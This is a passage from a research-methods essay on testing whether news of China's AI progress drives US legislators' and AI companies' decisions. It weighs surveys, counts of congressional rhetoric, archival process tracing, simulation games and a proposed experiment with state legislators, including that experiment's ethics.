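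When nearly everyone has heard a piece of news, researchers have no unexposed group to compare with. Between the two surveys by Hatz and colleagues, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the share of local officials who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. Among Republicans, it rose from 43 to 68 percent. ChatGPT is a plausible cause, but nearly every official must have heard of it by the second survey, and the researchers say they cannot rule out other influences. The surveys also used separate random samples, so they can't show which officials changed their minds.

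DeepSeek's R1 was widely known, but it threatened some companies more than others. Researchers could compare companies that sold access to reasoning models with AI companies whose products R1 could not replace, such as image generators. If the first group brought forward its releases and the second did not, rivalry would be a likely reason. The comparison would not show whether executives feared a lasting defeat or only lower prices.

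### Matching race claims to votes and spending

Legislators produce a lot of text, and researchers can count the claims it makes about a technological race without interviewing anyone. For *Studying the narrative of US policy towards China*, Zhang and Wang have already collected China-related legislation from the three Congresses between 2017 and early 2023, and they found a surge in such bills.

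Researchers then have to decide which passages count as race claims. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which compares how language models and people code text, includes written rules for this kind of decision. Under its rule for emotive rhetoric, a passage counts if the speaker uses charged words to evoke a feeling, and strong language without a clear emotional purpose is a borderline case. A rule for race claims might require the speaker to name a rival and say or imply that arriving late would be harmful. "We cannot let China get there first" would meet that rule, but "China is investing in AI" would not, because it doesn't imply any harm from being late.

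The biggest problem with counting is that politicians use the same claim to support opposite policies. Roll Call's examples come mostly from hearings in early 2026. Representative Andy Barr, a Republican, said America was close to losing the AI race because China was building coal-fired power stations. Brett Guthrie, another Republican, mentioned the race while promoting a bill to waive environmental rules for mineral refineries. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, cited it to criticise Trump for letting AI chips go to China. Senator Ted Cruz, whom Abiri quotes, said the way to win was to avoid "European-style regulations".

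A researcher who matched the number of claims to votes on chip exports might find no relationship, because the claims of Meeks and his opponents would cancel out. A better test would also record what each speaker wanted and check whether that changed after news about China. Cruz already spoke of losing AI leadership to China and Russia in 2016, before Beijing published its plan to lead the world in AI. A politician who has said much the same thing for ten years may well be sincere, but counting such claims would show little about how he responds to news.

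*All Talk, No Action?* (Gawehns, 2025) argues that how much attention members of Congress pay to foreign policy depends partly on whether their party holds the presidency. An apparent response to a Chinese breakthrough could therefore be a response to an election. Earlier research on almost a million speeches in the British House of Commons, summarised in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argues that politicians use emotive language strategically, especially when more of the public is listening. Comparing audiences might therefore help test whether race talk is a political tool. If it is, members of Congress should use it more in televised hearings than in obscure ones on the same subject.

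### Reading the archives

Historians can follow a single decision from one document to the next and check each explanation for it against what they find. Political scientists call this method process tracing.

A hoop test is one that rules out an explanation if the explanation fails it. For example, if news about a rival caused a decision, the leader must have heard the news before making the decision. The claim that DeepSeek's R1 led Trump to revoke Biden's order on AI fails this test, because the Republicans had promised the repeal six months before R1 was released. Passing the test would have been much weaker evidence for the claim than failing is against it, since leaders hear plenty of news that they don't act on.

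A smoking gun is evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false. For example, a chief executive might approve a two-month delay for safety tests on Monday, learn on Tuesday that a competitor is about to release a model, and cancel the delay on Wednesday in a memo that gives the competitor's release as the reason. Few companies would leave such a clear record even if they were racing, so failing to find one is only weak evidence against the explanation.

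This example uses invented probabilities to illustrate how much each kind of evidence should change a historian's mind. The historian starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a rival caused the decision.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the rival was the cause | Chance of finding it if not | New estimate if found | New estimate if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader heard the news first | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
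| Memo cancelling the delay | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The main flaw in archival evidence is selection bias. The most informative records of the frontier AI companies are private, and the public sees only those that a litigant or leaker has an interest in releasing. Government files may stay closed for decades. Historians can add to the bias by deciding what counts as decisive evidence after reading the files. Writing down the tests before opening the archive would prevent this, but it would not make up for missing records.

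### Games with experienced officials

Researchers can also have former ministers, officers or diplomats play out a race and watch how they decide. In a 1997 experiment that Dietrich and colleagues describe, Alex Mintz and others had 44 senior Air Force officers make a decision on a computer and recorded how they reached it. The officers tended to compare whole options by their expected results only in the second stage.

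The same technique could show what information leaders look at in a race. Players might have files on the rival's progress, public opinion and the budget. A player who is responding to the rival should open the file on its progress before choosing a policy, while one who is looking for an argument to justify a policy could choose it first and read about the rival afterwards.

Designers have to decide whether to call the rival China or make up a country. *Abstraction in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) examines this choice between abstract and detailed material. Using an imaginary rival keeps players' existing opinions of China from influencing their decisions, but it also prevents experienced players from using much of the knowledge that makes them worth recruiting.

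The main weakness of games is that they have no real consequences. A retired general who loses nothing in an imaginary race may enjoy taking risks that he would have refused in office. Games also require many participants, because players in the same room influence each other and each game therefore counts as roughly one observation. Forty officials in teams of five make eight games, perhaps four with a close rival and four without. If the team speeds up in all four games with a close rival and in none of the others, the probability of that split occurring by chance is one in 70. If one of the four teams with a close rival holds back, the probability rises to one in 14, which is too high to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance.

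### A study of state legislators

The best study that researchers could run soon would probably recruit American state legislators. There are 7,383 of them, they write laws on AI, and enough of them might take part. If 15 percent did, the study would have about 1,100 participants. The researchers would publish their predictions and method of analysis before starting.

It would go through five steps:

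1. Every legislator guesses how China compares with the United States on two measures, such as the speed of building power stations and the supply of advanced chips. They also say how dangerous they think AI is and how much a country would lose by coming second.
2. A random half write two or three sentences about a time when colleagues stopped consulting them. The others describe a typical working day. This shortens and adapts Renshon's essay task, and everyone then rates how much influence they feel they have.
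3. A random third learn the true figure for a measure on which China leads. Another third learn the true figure for one on which it trails, and the rest read neutral facts about AI companies.
4. Each legislator may sign a letter to the leaders of their chamber. One letter asks for faster approval of data centres and the other for safety tests before powerful models go into use. Signing neither is also allowed.
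5. Everyone sees both figures.

Signing a letter is politically riskier than answering a survey, because it can annoy donors, voters and colleagues, but it is less risky than casting a vote. The researchers would therefore check whether the letters predicted how participants voted on AI bills in the next session.

With about 370 legislators in each information group, the study could detect a difference of roughly 10 points between those who read that China leads and those who read that it trails. If the figures changed what legislators believed about China but not which letters they signed, this would count against the rational view. A defender of that view could reply that the legislators thought they were in Game A. The researchers would therefore predict in advance that the effect would be largest among legislators who see a moderate danger and a heavy penalty for coming second. If even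 those legislators showed no effect, the defender would find the result hard to explain away.

If the essay made legislators feel less influential but did not increase their support for speed, that would count against the view that leaders fear losing relevance. The essay groups are larger, so this comparison could detect a difference of about 8 points. The study would be much worse at detecting whether the essay has a larger effect when China is ahead. The effect would have to be about 20 points larger in that case, so failing to find a difference would be very weak evidence that none exists.

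Legislators whom term limits prevent from running again are the most useful participants for testing the political explanation. If they responded to the figures as strongly as colleagues who can run again, re-election could not be the main reason for the response. Some will be planning to run for another office or become lobbyists, so the researchers should also ask about their plans.

The study could also include a list experiment, which lets people admit something without anyone knowing who admitted it. Half of the legislators would see four harmless statements about how they write speeches and would report only how many were true of them. The other half would see the same four and a fifth, "I mention China mainly because it wins support." If the averages were 1.9 and 2.2, about 30 percent of legislators would be admitting to the fifth. Haley Swedlund used this method with senior officials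 who manage foreign aid and, according to Dietrich and colleagues, estimated that over 45 percent thought their agency would keep paying a government after severe repression if that government cooperated in other ways. Among 1,100 legislators the margin of error would be about 12 points either way, so an estimate near zero would count against the political explanation. With 87 members of the House, the margin would be about 42 points, which is too wide to be useful.

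Testing the business explanation would require a parallel study of executives, since legislators don't run companies. Researchers would give executives a true figure about a competitor, ask what sales and borrowing costs they expected, and later check their companies' accounts to see how much they had invested. If executives who learned that a competitor was ahead invested more without changing their expectations of sales or borrowing costs, ordinary business incentives would be a poor explanation. There are too few frontier AI companies for this kind of experiment, so evidence about their leaders' motives will have to come mostly from archives.

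### Deception and the risk of feeding a race

Every figure in the study would be true, but some could still mislead participants. A legislator who learns only that China builds power stations faster may conclude that China is winning overall. For this reason, everyone would see both figures at the end, and the consent form should say that participants will receive different facts at first. Dietrich and colleagues also advise researchers to consider how much time they are taking from officials' duties. Many officials cannot accept payment, but they may value a short briefing on the results.

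Once all the legislators have seen both figures, they know the same facts, so researchers can't use their later votes to measure the first figure's effect. Researchers could wait a year before correcting the impression, but some legislators might then pass real laws based on half the evidence. The experiment should not itself distort policy, so researchers have to correct the impression straight away.

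The letters raise the same issue on a smaller scale. About 370 people would choose a letter just after reading that China leads. Legislators should be able to change or withdraw their letter once they have seen both figures, and the researchers would analyse the first choice but send only the final one. Telling participants this in advance would make the first signature less of a commitment and so weaken the measure. Withholding it would be a mild deception, and researchers who promise politicians honesty should probably accept the weaker measure.

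If a study finds that legislators loosen rules after hearing that China leads, publishing it also risks confirming to lobbyists that the message works. But lobbyists have used this message for years without such evidence, and the same results would show legislators how easily one selective fact can sway them.
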